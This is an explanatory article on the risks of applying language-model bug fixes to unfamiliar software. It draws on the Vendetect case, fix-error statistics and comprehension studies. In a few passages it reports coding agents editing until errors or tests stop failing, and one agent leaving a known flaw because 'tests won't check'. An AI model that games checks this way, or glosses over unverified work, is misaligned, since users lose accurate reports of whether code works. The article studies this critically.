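# Debugging an Unfamiliar System with a Language Model's Suggested Fix: How Plausible Patches Add Risk

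## What goes wrong when a fix is applied without understanding the system

Programmers have always had to debug some code that other people wrote, and language models have made this work much easier to start. Someone who has never opened a program's source can paste in an error message and get an explanation and a proposed change within a minute or so. Many of these changes are right, but others are wrong in a way that is hard to notice, because the error goes away and the person has no independent idea of how the program should behave.

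### A crash in Vendetect

*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in December 2025, gives an unusually complete account of one wrong fix. It was written by the developer of Vendetect, a tool for detecting copied code. The user gives Vendetect two repositories (a repository is a project's files together with their change history). According to the tool's package page, Trail of Bits' *vendetect*, it then displays similar files side by side with a similarity percentage.

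A developer who suspected that a new open-source project had taken their code ran Vendetect on the two repositories. Vendetect stopped and printed a stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when a program fails. The trace was the visible symptom of the failure.

The developer asked for help from Claude, Anthropic's language model, which worked as a coding agent, meaning that it read files, edited code and ran commands over many steps. Claude went through the source and the trace and blamed a recursive function, one that calls itself, in the part of Vendetect that analyses repositories in Git, the program that keeps a project's history. Each unfinished call takes up memory, and in Python, the language of this function, calls that nest too deeply crash the program. The suspicion was therefore reasonable as a general point about Python. Claude wrote a patch, a change to code or configuration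 meant to remove a fault, that replaced the recursion with a loop. It then sent the project a bug report and a pull request, which is a code change proposed for review before the project merges it.

The pull request went to Vendetect's developer, who had written the function months earlier and found Claude's explanation plausible. When he ran the patched version, it no longer crashed, but it also reported nothing. He ran the test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether parts of the code produce the expected results, and tests failed. The rewrite had caused a regression, which is a failure in behaviour that worked before a change, and the behaviour it broke was the tool's whole purpose.

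He also knew that the structure of Git repositories limits the inputs to that function, so it never calls itself more than a few levels deep, which made the diagnosis doubtful. He went back to the unpatched code, reproduced the crash and found the real cause within minutes. The repository being examined contained two files whose names differed only in whether the first letter was capitalized. Git treats those as separate files, but the default file system on macOS, which both people were using, treats the two names as the same, and Git raises an error when they collide. Vendetect printed Git's error followed by its own stack trace, which made the error easy to miss.

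The collision was the root cause, meaning the condition that produces the symptom and whose removal prevents it. It came from the input and the operating system, not the recursive function. The crash would probably never have appeared on Linux, where file systems normally keep the colliding names apart. Vendetect's developer eventually changed the tool, but only to handle the collision and print a readable message.

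The rewrite most likely stopped the crash because the broken loop passed nothing on to the rest of the program, so Vendetect never reached the Git operation that had been failing. This was worse than a crash, because an empty list from a tool that lists copied code looks much like a finding that nobody copied anything. The developer who suspected copying might well have dropped the suspicion. Security auditors use Vendetect too. Trail of Bits' *Detecting code copying at scale with Vendetect* (2025) gives the example of an auditor who finds copied OpenSSL code, traces it to the exact commit (a single recorded change) it came from, and checks whether that version had the Heartbleed vulnerability. With the patched tool, that auditor would have had no match to trace.

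### Three steps to a wrong fix

The case follows a pattern with three steps:

1. A person or a model forms a wrong belief about the system. Claude's was that the recursion could run deep.
2. A patch based on that belief removes the symptom.
3. Someone accepts the patch because the symptom has gone.

The Vendetect patch got through two of these and failed at the last, largely because the reviewer happened to be the tool's author and checked the program's output as well as whether it crashed. Most people who ask a model about unfamiliar software have no such reviewer. If the developer had kept the patched copy on their own machine, nobody else would have looked at it.

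Accepting the patch at that point feels like sound reasoning, which is part of the trouble. The diagnosis predicted that the crash would stop, and it stopped. How much this should count depends on how often a patch based on a wrong diagnosis would have stopped the crash too. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the diagnosis is right go up by the factor

P(symptom gone | diagnosis right) / P(symptom gone | diagnosis wrong).

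The disappearance of a crash after a patch can be very weak evidence that the diagnosis was correct, because a patch can easily stop a crash without fixing its cause. It can skip the failing step, catch the error and discard it, or return an empty result. Suppose a correct diagnosis always leads to a patch that stops the crash, and a wrong one does so only one time in twenty. Then the crash's disappearance multiplies the odds that the diagnosis is correct by twenty, and accepting the patch is fairly sensible. But the easier it is for a patch based on a wrong diagnosis to stop the crash, the smaller that factor becomes. A coding agent that can rerun the program will often keep editing until the error stops, which can bring the factor down to about one, so that the crash's disappearance barely changes the odds.

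The same arithmetic applies to tests if the agent edits until they pass. Researchers therefore distinguish a plausible patch, which passes the available tests whether or not it is right, from a correct patch, which removes the root cause and keeps all other intended behaviour. The Vendetect rewrite was not even plausible by that definition, since it failed tests the project already had. Automation bias can also lead people to accept a patch too soon, because they rely on automated advice, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for themselves.

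### What it means to understand a system

Trail of Bits compares a language model to a person on their first day with a codebase, who lacks the context for why things are the way they are. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't specify what that context is. Access to the code was not the problem, since Claude had Vendetect's complete source and could read it faster than any person.

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, meaning that someone who has the theory of an activity can carry it out and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain what each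 part of the text corresponds to in the world and why each part is as it is. When someone asks for a change, the programmer can also see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where the change belongs.

Claude's patch misidentified the cause of the problem as recursion that looked risky. Vendetect's developer knew the recursion was safe because the structure of Git repositories kept it shallow, and his eventual change addressed the name collision itself.

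Naur supported his view with experience from large projects. In one, a group wrote a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) for a programming language, and a second group set out to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group was highly motivated and had the annotated source, extensive written discussion of the design and personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. The first group spotted these cases at once and proposed simple alternatives within the existing structure. Later, other programmers took over the compiler without that guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

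His other case is closer to debugging. A company sold a factory monitoring system with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. The company's programmers who diagnosed faults had worked on the system full time for years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and the annotated source code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance from the company's staff, but still regularly ran into problems that the company's fault-finding programmers could easily clear up.

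Naur concluded from this that nobody can fully express a program's theory in writing and that re-establishing it from documents alone is "strictly impossible". A couple of anecdotes can't support a conclusion that strong. He softened it almost at once, allowing that such a revival, though at best costly, might produce a theory somewhat different from the original. For debugging, a weaker claim is enough: the text often doesn't contain the reason, whether or not it could. In the Vendetect case, a one-line comment could have stated the missing fact, that Git's structure keeps this recursion shallow. Even that comment might have failed, since Trail of Bits allows that Claude may have noticed the constraint and not found it convincing. But much of what Naur called theory seems to be similarly short and possible to express in writing, and missing only because nobody wrote it down.

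In other cases, the code alone cannot show what the programmer intended. Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a C function that adds one to a whole number into Python. All three models produced the obvious translation, which is not equivalent to the original. On most machines, a C integer of this type can be no larger than 2,147,483,647, and the C language leaves undefined what happens when a program adds one to that value. Python returns 2,147,483,648. Perhaps the original programmer knew that the number would never get that high, or perhaps code elsewhere depends on what one particular compiler does at the limit. The function's text would be the same either way, so the intention has to be learned from another source. A good human translator would very likely have written the same Python, and it would have been fine in most programs, so the example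 is weak evidence against language models in particular.

Someone who tells a model to "fix the authentication bug" is assuming that the model knows which authentication system they mean, what counts as fixed and which security properties the change must preserve. An engineer who knows the system can supply those facts when the answer looks odd, but a newcomer usually can't and may not realise that the model has guessed.

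### How often people get fixes wrong

Programmers were writing wrong fixes long before language models existed. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011), the best-known measurement of the problem in operating systems, sampled fixes for bugs that surfaced after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system that had been in development for twelve years. Between 14.8% and 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected end users. The researchers give these figures as lower bounds. Among the common bug types, fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of activities running at once, were wrong most often, at 39%.

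*Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a software developer's blog post about the study, reports that almost half of the wrong fixes led to crashes, hangs, data corruption or security problems. The post also cites a lower estimate of how often fixes go wrong, from the software researcher Capers Jones. He put the share of repairs that introduce a new defect at about 7%, rising above 20% in very complex and badly structured applications. Some of the difference is probably a matter of definition, because Jones counted only repairs that add a defect, and a fix can also be wrong because it fails to cure the original fault.

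Yin and colleagues studied incorrect fixes in operating systems and concluded that the developers and reviewers responsible usually did not know enough about the code involved. Developers who had never before touched the files in question wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes.

The 27% is the share of wrong fixes that newcomers made. Working out how often newcomers' own fixes were wrong also requires knowing what proportion of all fixes they made. Suppose the overall error rate was 20%, roughly the middle of the range. If newcomers made 10% of all fixes, 54% of their fixes would have been wrong (0.27 × 0.20 / 0.10), against about 16% for everyone else. If they made 27% of all fixes, their error rate would have been the same 20% as their colleagues', and having touched the file before would have made no difference. Newcomers probably did worse, given what the researchers concluded about knowledge,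 but the 27% alone isn't enough to establish that.

The remaining 73% of the wrong fixes came from people who had already worked on the files. Having edited a file is a weak measure of understanding, and Naur would not have accepted it as one. Still, the figure is a reason to doubt that a fix is safe if it comes from somebody who knows the code.

These figures are the right baseline for a model's fixes. A language model that got one fix in six wrong would be doing about as well as professional operating-system developers did in 2011 on bugs of that difficulty. Trail of Bits asserted in December 2025 that models were not close to the human error rate, but it gave no measurement, and the claim may now be out of date.

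### What stronger models change

By late 2026, wrong fixes could not simply be blamed on weak models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubles about every 3.6 months. *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (Antipov, 2026) reports that METR's researchers often could not find experts who beat the best models at programming and optimisation, but that the models' advantage shrank quickly on tasks that called for a decision nobody could check at once. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI reported that its models do less well on the work its employees give them than on METR's original,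 easily checked tasks.

A small experiment from April 2026 gives some idea of what can go wrong when the coding is competent. *AI Can Find the Code. It Didn't Know How the System Worked*, an engineer's blog post, describes a trial on Jenkins, an open-source program of about two million lines that automatically builds and tests software. The engineer picked 21 past bug fixes that came with tests. For each, he restored the code to its state just before the fix, added the test, confirmed that it failed, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a repair and ran the test again. Claude fixed 12 of the 21 bugs when given only the description from the bug tracker, and 13 when given a full description that named the exact files to change.

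The small gap between those two numbers suggests that search was mostly not the difficulty, although the engineer had expected it to be. The failed patches were coherent code, often in a sensible-looking place. In one, Claude was asked to stop Jenkins from deleting a build that was still running, and it added a check to the command-line instruction for deleting builds. The developers' own fix put the rule inside the delete operation, so it applied however the request arrived. In another, Claude added expiry dates for access tokens to the internal logic but never connected them to the part of the program that receives web requests, so Jenkins silently ignored the dates that users entered.

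A third failure is weaker evidence. Jenkins was doing unnecessary work when it updated its list of machines, and the developers fixed this by having the calling code pass in the machines that had changed. A test that uses this new parameter will reject any fix that avoids the unnecessary work in another way, even a good one.

Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, also fixed 13 from the bug-tracker description alone, one more than Sonnet, and both models failed the same eight tasks. The engineer concluded that better models would not remove this kind of failure, but 21 bugs and two models are limited evidence for that. METR's November report covers models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, which may well pass more of the tasks. The build-deletion patch is the most relevant example for someone debugging unfamiliar software. In the trial, a test written by the Jenkins developers exposed the faulty patch.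 Without that test, someone who had met the problem at the command line would have run the same command again, seen Jenkins refuse to delete the running build, and assumed the fault was fixed.

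## Learning how the system works before changing it

A good repair of the Jenkins deletion bug depended on knowing that requests to delete a build can arrive by several routes, which all lead to the same operation. A newcomer could probably find this out quickly if they thought to look. Much of what a person needs to know before editing similarly concerns the component that the patch will change (a function, a file or a service) and whatever is directly around it, so they usually don't need to learn the whole system.

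### What to find out before editing

Before changing a component, a person should know what it is for, what calls it, which inputs it is guaranteed to receive, what depends on its output, and how to undo the change. Each answer can come from several places.

| What to know | In the code and tests | In the history, or from the owners | What to ask a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the component is for | Documentation, comments, names of its tests | The commit that introduced it and the discussion around that commit | What does this do, and which lines show it? |
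| What calls it | A search for its name; a stack trace from a real run | Other projects, scheduled jobs or customers that use it | Which routes lead here? Give the file and line for each. |
| Which inputs it can count on | Type declarations, checks made by the callers, values used in tests | Past bugs about odd inputs; business rules that nobody wrote down | What can each caller pass, and what rules out everything else? |
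| What depends on its output | Code that uses the returned value, or reads the files and records it writes | Teams and reports that rely on those files and records | What would go wrong if this returned nothing? |
| How to undo a change | Whether the change alters stored data | How the team reversed earlier changes; which backups exist | What would remain after we restored the old code? |

A file's commit history is easy to overlook. Git's blame command shows who last changed each line and in which commit. The commit message often refers to a bug report. A line that looks pointless is sometimes an earlier fix, and removing it would bring the old bug back.

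Searching for a function's name finds direct calls, but it can miss calls from configuration files or other projects, and calls where the program assembles the name while running. Printing a stack trace from inside the function shows the route that one request took to reach it, but not the routes that nobody has tried.

Input guarantees are probably the hardest of the five to find, because something outside the code may enforce them, as Git's structure did in the Vendetect case. A developer can test a suspected guarantee by adding a temporary assertion, which stops the program if a stated condition is false, and then running the tests and trying some real data. If the assertion stops the program, the guarantee doesn't exist. Otherwise, the result is useful evidence for the guarantee but not proof, because inputs that weren't tried might still violate it.

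A similar experiment works for the function's output. In a scratch copy, the person writes down which tests should fail if the function returned an empty result, changes it to do so, and runs the tests. An unexpected failure reveals a dependency they didn't know about. If no test fails, the tests aren't checking this function's output and will be little help in judging a patch to it.

Undoing a change is simple if it touches only code and is in its own commit, since Git can reverse that commit alone. It is much harder once the new code has deleted records, rewritten files in another format or sent messages, because restoring the old code doesn't undo any of that. The question of how to undo a change is especially important for someone who can only partly answer the other four.

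Owners are most useful for facts that the code doesn't contain. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a qualitative study of junior developers, found that in 12 of 13 accounts, the developers had stopped asking senior colleagues about syntax or library choice because AI already answered those questions. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and architectural decisions, which seems a sensible use of an owner's time.

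A coding agent can draft answers to most of these questions within minutes. If it has to give a file and line for each answer, the newcomer can open and read the relevant code. Its main weakness is that it mostly answers what people ask. A developer quoted in *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) complained that an AI answer "only covers the range of questions I have in my mind". A standard list of questions helps because the newcomer doesn't have to think of them.

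### Finishing a task without learning the code

Experiments so far mostly suggest that people don't learn how a system works just by working on a fix with a model.

In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) came closest to studying people changing software they don't know. They gave 15 computer science graduate students 3,818 lines of an existing sports-analytics web application and up to 30 minutes to add each of two similarly difficult features. The students built the first feature without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions inside the editor. After each feature, they took a ten-minute test on what the functions in a file were for, which files a given change would involve, where to look for the cause of a bug, and what removing a block of code would do.

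With Copilot, the students finished the first part of a feature in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 automated tests, up from 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores averaged 48% with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.59). One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer and then scored 5 out of 15 on comprehension.

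The Copilot round always came second, so the students had already worked in the same application for up to half an hour. That should have raised their scores, although tiredness may have lowered them. With only 15 students and scores this spread out, a real change of two points out of 15 in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that Copilot harmed understanding, but fairly good evidence that passing tests is a poor sign of understanding, since the students passed 71% more tests with no measurable gain in comprehension.

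Larger experiments have found an actual loss, though they mostly tested people on code they had just produced rather than on a system they had to learn. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small browser game. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

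Agent users completed more of the game and finished sooner than chatbot users, but they knew less about the resulting code. They correctly identified the purpose of a piece of their code 63% of the time, compared with 86% for chatbot users. When shown their own code beside another version that did the same thing, they picked out their own 59% of the time, not much better than guessing, compared with 96% for chatbot users. The groups were almost equal at predicting what a change to the code would do, at 74% and 75%.

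Failing to recognise one's own code matters little for debugging, because the two versions were equivalent. Not knowing what the code is for is more serious. The result on predictions is encouraging because anyone judging a patch has to predict its effects, but the researchers acknowledge that the prediction questions may have been too easy.

The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their game with only the chatbot to help, and the two groups did about equally well. In the researchers' statistical model, agent users gained an estimated 18 percentage points from starting with better code and lost an estimated 20 from understanding it less. So understanding the code seems to have helped students add features, but starting with better code could make up for understanding it less.

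In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested 69 people, including 14 professional developers. Each participant did one task with AI and one without. Median task completeness was 84% with AI and 35% without. The median share of correct answers about their own code was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. Participants could look at the code as they answered, so the questions tested more than memory. After adjusting for experience, task and similar differences, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points.

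The loss was small compared with the large gain in output, but it was much bigger where AI helped most. Master's students who wrote a set of tests from scratch averaged 55% correct answers with AI and 93% without. For professionals and researchers alone, the estimated effect was about the same size as for all participants, but there were too few of them to distinguish it from zero.

Most of the gap in recall seems to arise while people are working, rather than from faster forgetting afterwards. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 undergraduates three short exercises in C, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. ChatGPT users scored higher on the exercises (89% against 69%) but lower on a recall quiz straight afterwards (41% against 53%). Two days later the recall scores were almost unchanged, at 39% and 52%. ChatGPT users also regarded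 only 45% of the submitted code as their own, compared with 81% in the web search group. They spent about 16 minutes on the exercises, while the web search group spent 24, so part of the difference in recall may come from spending less time with the code.

### Debugging skill and the effort of reading

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people learning a new tool, which debugging unfamiliar software often requires. The study recruited 52 Python programmers who had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks with it. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which saw their code and could write the full answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

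In Anthropic's study, participants who had the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67% (p = 0.01). The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that may have been due to chance. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

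The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and diagnose errors in code, and narrowest on the questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it, but their explanation is plausible. People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to work out the causes themselves. Someone who has a model repair every failure misses that practice, and would be less prepared when the model's repair is wrong.

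Asking a model only to explain existing code should be safer. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 computer science students. Each student read six Java programs of roughly 30 to 70 lines, three with Google's Gemini available and three without, and then answered four questions about each program without AI. Throughout, a small motor on the student's shoulder or arm buzzed every few seconds, and the student pressed a button each time. Slower presses indicate that the main task is taking more attention.

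The presses were 11.2% slower on average with Gemini. They were still 6.9% slower during the quiz, when the students no longer had access to it, yet the students did not report a heavier workload. Quiz scores were nearly identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with Gemini and 3.23 without.

Checking an explanation against the code takes effort, so the extra effort isn't necessarily a bad sign. In this experiment the extra effort brought no measurable benefit, but the programs were easy enough that students got full marks on about half of them, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also wrote the programs for the experiment, with no outside libraries, so students didn't have to search for callers or work out what depended on an output. Explanations may well be more useful in a large codebase, where finding the relevant code is a bigger part of the work.

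### Ways of using a model that went with better understanding

Participants differed widely, which the averages don't show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings of those who had the assistant and grouped these participants by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
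| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The last row is closest to how many people debug with a model, and the people in it scored lowest and took longest. The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, close to the 67% of those who worked without AI. This suggests that asking questions does more to prevent a loss of understanding than to add to what a person would have learned alone.

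These groups are tiny, and nobody assigned people to them. Someone who is already lost will probably paste in more errors and ask for more repairs, so poor understanding may have led to the habit, rather than the habit to the low scores. Balepur and colleagues could partly check for this because they had first measured each student's background knowledge. Agent users who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on comprehension, against 62% for those who accepted changes by sending the next prompt. The careful reviewers also knew more to begin with, and the pattern held after adjusting for that, but even this group scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84%.

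Going back to the code seems to matter too. Qiao and colleagues split their 15 students by comprehension score and compared how they had worked with Copilot. The higher-scoring half switched from writing code to looking at code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the lower-scoring half. The higher-scoring half also spent less of their time reading Copilot's replies, 8% compared with 24%. Again, these differences don't show that the way students worked caused their better or worse comprehension.

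The evidence on explanations is more mixed than it appears in the table. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six agent users who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on comprehension, about the same as people who pasted in the task description (65%). People who described the change they wanted in terms of specific code elements averaged 74%. One of the explanation requests was simply to explain the whole project, which may teach less than a question about a particular line. People may also read the explanation instead of the code. Roughly a quarter of White and colleagues' students did this, and one reported missing "a lot of vital information" as a result.

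On this evidence, the most sensible habit before applying a fix is to read the patch file by file together with the surrounding code, ask the model about each line whose purpose is unclear, and then try to answer the five questions without looking at its replies. A feeling of not understanding the code also deserves attention, because in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of how well they understood their code tracked their actual scores moderately well.

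### Whether other developers can maintain the code

Most of this evidence comes from students and short tasks. Qiao and colleagues, Balepur and colleagues, White and colleagues, and Bergh and Vassar tested only students, and 47 of the 69 people in Martin-Lopez and colleagues' experiment were students. No coding task ran longer than 75 minutes, and nobody had to return to a system after weeks away. Most of the assistants were also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Newer models may explain code better, but they also leave people with fewer errors to work through, so it is hard to guess in which direction the results would change.

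The main contrary evidence comes from *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The researchers preregistered it, publishing their plan before they collected data. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned the resulting code to new developers, who had to extend it without AI. If AI-assisted code were harder to understand, the new developers should have taken longer to extend it.

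The median completion time was 136 minutes for code that had been written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). An automated measure of code quality was slightly higher for the AI-assisted code, again without a significant difference overall. In the first phase, AI had cut the median completion time by 30.7%.

This is good evidence against the idea that AI help routinely produces code that is hard to work with, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. The second phase had about 75 participants instead of the planned 128. For code by developers who habitually used AI, the estimated effect on the next person's time ranges from 45% faster to 32% slower. About half the participants took breaks, so many of the completion times are their own estimates. The tools date from late 2024 and were mostly code completion and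 chat, with no agent doing a whole task by itself. The first author works for CodeScene, the company that makes the quality measure, though the completion times don't depend on that measure.

Borg and colleagues measured how easily a second developer could work with the code, while the comprehension studies measured what the first developer knew about it. Both sets of results can be true, because a person can hand over clear code that they couldn't have explained themselves. This is mildly reassuring for a newcomer who has to debug AI-assisted code, but less so for anyone who hopes to ask the developer who submitted the code why it works the way it does.

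Developers often report learning from AI. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and developers also reported learning new skills. The question invited positive answers, and nobody tested the skills. Developers also described writing down knowledge they had kept in their heads, so that AI agents could use it as context. If teams keep those notes accurate, newcomers could learn from them some of the reasons that Naur thought a program's text and documents leave out.

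## Testing the model's explanation of the fault

A model usually explains what went wrong when it suggests a patch. A person can check that explanation before changing any code, which is often easier than judging the patch because the explanation contains specific claims about existing code. Claude's Vendetect patch, for example, depended on the single claim that a function called itself too many times.

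### How a false statement becomes a wrong patch

In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often statements like this are false and how often they lead to an incorrect patch. They ran four models from DeepSeek and Qwen as coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real projects. They chose these open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because commercial providers typically hide the full text of their models' reasoning.

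This gave 400 runs, of which 212 passed the tests. A language model extracted about 191 statements from the reasoning in each run, taking every one that could be checked against the task description, the original code or a library's documentation. A separate agent then gathered evidence on each statement without seeing the patch or the test results. A statement counts as a faulty claim if the evidence contradicts it.

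The checking agent rejected 11.2% of the 76,537 claims. The researchers reviewed a sample of these rejections and agreed with 86.3% of them, so they estimate that at least 9.6% of all the claims were faulty. This is a lower bound because nobody searched for faulty claims that the agent had missed.

| What the claim is about | Share of all claims | Rejected as faulty | Share of the claims traced to patch defects |
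|---|---|---|---|
| How the existing code behaves | 43.9% | 13.5% | 37.9% |
| What the task requires | 31.9% | 5.5% | 33.5% |
| What a proposed fix will achieve | 22.0% | 14.7% | 27.5% |

The remaining few claims are about where the code falls short of the task. Agents can mostly get the requirements from SWE-bench Pro's detailed task descriptions, but they have to infer how the existing code behaves after reading only part of it. Someone who pastes in an error message provides far less information, so faulty claims about what the program should do are probably more common in ordinary debugging than in this experiment.

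Only 11.3% of the confirmed faulty claims named something wrong or nonexistent. The most common kind, a third of the total, misdescribed how existing code behaved. In one run, a model added a method to validate a program's settings for Redis, a data store, and claimed that the configuration loader would call it. The loader validates only the top-level sections, so the method never ran and the program accepted invalid settings. Looking up the names in that explanation would not have exposed the error, but a temporary print statement in the new method would have shown that nothing called it.

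For each of the 188 failed runs, a researcher worked out an edit that would make the patch correct, then read all of the agent's reasoning to find faulty claims related to the defects. At least one such claim appeared in 127 runs (67.6%), and there were 182 in total. A failed run contained about 25 faulty claims on average, and only about one in 26 was directly linked to a defect.

To test the links, the researchers then replayed each of these runs to the point just before the agent submitted its patch, sent a message correcting one claim, and asked for a revision. In 162 of 182 replays (89.0%), the new patch fixed the linked defect. The revisions changed a median of 13 lines in patches that had originally changed a median of 101.

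This is good evidence that agents act on a correction. It is weaker evidence that the false belief caused the defect, because someone who already knew the repair wrote the correction, and no comparison message pointed to the same lines without mentioning the claim. The difference hardly matters to a person debugging, since giving the model one true fact about the right part of the code will probably get that defect fixed.

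Correcting a claim often doesn't complete the task, though. Only 21 of the 182 corrections (11.5%) made a failed run pass, because many patches had other defects and the tests sometimes didn't cover the repaired behaviour. For example, a model working on the forum software NodeBB had to reserve certain tags for privileged users, and decided that the comparison with the reserved names should be "Probably exact". NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could still create the reserved tag "locked" by typing it in capitals. Correcting the claim fixed this but didn't change the test results.

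Correcting all the linked claims at once resolved only 22 of the 188 failed runs. In 61 of the runs, the researchers found no faulty claim behind the defects. In some of those runs, the agent reasoned correctly but then made a mistake while editing, such as deleting a function from one file and failing to add it to another. Even a perfect check of the explanation would miss such mistakes.

### Why successful runs contain faulty claims too

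Of the 212 runs that passed, 205 (96.7%) contained at least one faulty claim. Wang and colleagues give two reasons why these claims often do no harm.

A patch can still be correct after the agent makes a false claim if the agent discovers the error in time. A Qwen model working on the web browser qutebrowser assumed that a library treated version 5.4 as equal to 5.4.0, then corrected the assumption when its own check failed. A patch can also be correct if it doesn't rely on the false claim. In another qutebrowser task, a DeepSeek model said that all the browser's site-specific workarounds had automatically generated names. One didn't, but the workaround the model was adding did, so the patch handled it correctly.

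A false sentence in an explanation is therefore a poor reason to reject the patch. The share of claims that were faulty was only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points higher in failed runs than in successful ones. This share is also a poor guide to a model's quality. The newer Qwen model completed 61 tasks to its predecessor's 44, but its share of faulty claims was higher, at 12.0% against 9.8%, mostly because its explanations included much more about how the existing code behaved.

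A reader should therefore look for the claim that the patch depends on, by asking of each statement in the explanation whether the edit would still make sense if that statement were false. Claude's general remark that recursion is risky in Python was true, but it gave no reason to rewrite this particular function without the further claim that the function recursed deeply.

Some of the runs counted as successful may also contain silent defects, which are errors in generated code that the supplied checks don't reveal. Wang and colleagues found several in patches that had passed. In one, a model left a known flaw in place because "tests won't check". When a model's reasoning is visible, it is worth searching for remarks like this and for hedges such as "probably", because they mark things the model identified but didn't verify.

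### Asking the model whether it is sure

The easiest way to check an explanation is to ask the model again. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that this works badly. The researchers collected 1,756 explanations from three automated repair systems, and at least two experienced annotators compared each with the developers' own fix. The annotators judged 1,217 explanations (69.3%) to be wrong. The systems used CodeLlama 13B and GPT-4o, which are old models by now, so that rate is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The results of questioning the systems further are more likely to apply to newer models.

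Asking for the explanation several more times and comparing the answers caught 9% to 38% of the wrong explanations, depending on the system. Rewording the explanation and asking whether it still held caught 27% to 48%. Asking outright whether the explanation was untrue flagged almost every explanation from one system, right or wrong, but caught only 19% of the wrong ones from another.

One of their examples is a Java method that builds random strings without checking whether its list of permitted characters is empty. The repair system instead attributed the failure to a condition that tested whether two numbers were both zero, and said the method should test whether either was. The researchers rewrote the method in a different style without changing what it did, and asked again. The system gave the same wrong explanation and said it applied to the original too. Running the patched method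 with an empty list would have shown that the explanation was wrong, because the method would still have failed. In another case, a system warned of a stack overflow in a short method that never calls itself, a clearer example of the Vendetect mistake.

Nguyen Tung and colleagues did better by cross-examining the models about altered copies of the program, some with the original bug and some with a different one. This method caught 50% to 72% of the wrong explanations, and 88% to 96% of the explanations it flagged were wrong. The most common reason for a miss was that the model persisted in its mistake.

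If a model's later answers agree with its explanation, that should barely raise anyone's confidence in the explanation. A contradiction can be informative, though contradictions were rare for the GPT-4o system. Of all its explanations, 57% were wrong, compared with 92% of those that contradicted later answers. The tone of an explanation doesn't help, since Trail of Bits noted that Claude's detailed bug report on Vendetect contained no hedging.

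### Testing the explanation before editing

A better check is to find something that would look different if the explanation were wrong, and then look at it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Reproduce the failure on the unmodified code.
2. Shrink it to the smallest case that still fails.
3. Name a rival cause.
4. Write down an observation that would come out differently under the two causes.
5. Make that observation before editing anything.

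Reproducing the failure means running the original program on the original input and seeing the same error. The exact command, input and software versions are worth saving, if possible as a reproduction test that fails because of the fault and should pass once the fault is gone. Reproducing the failure led Vendetect's developer to the real cause.

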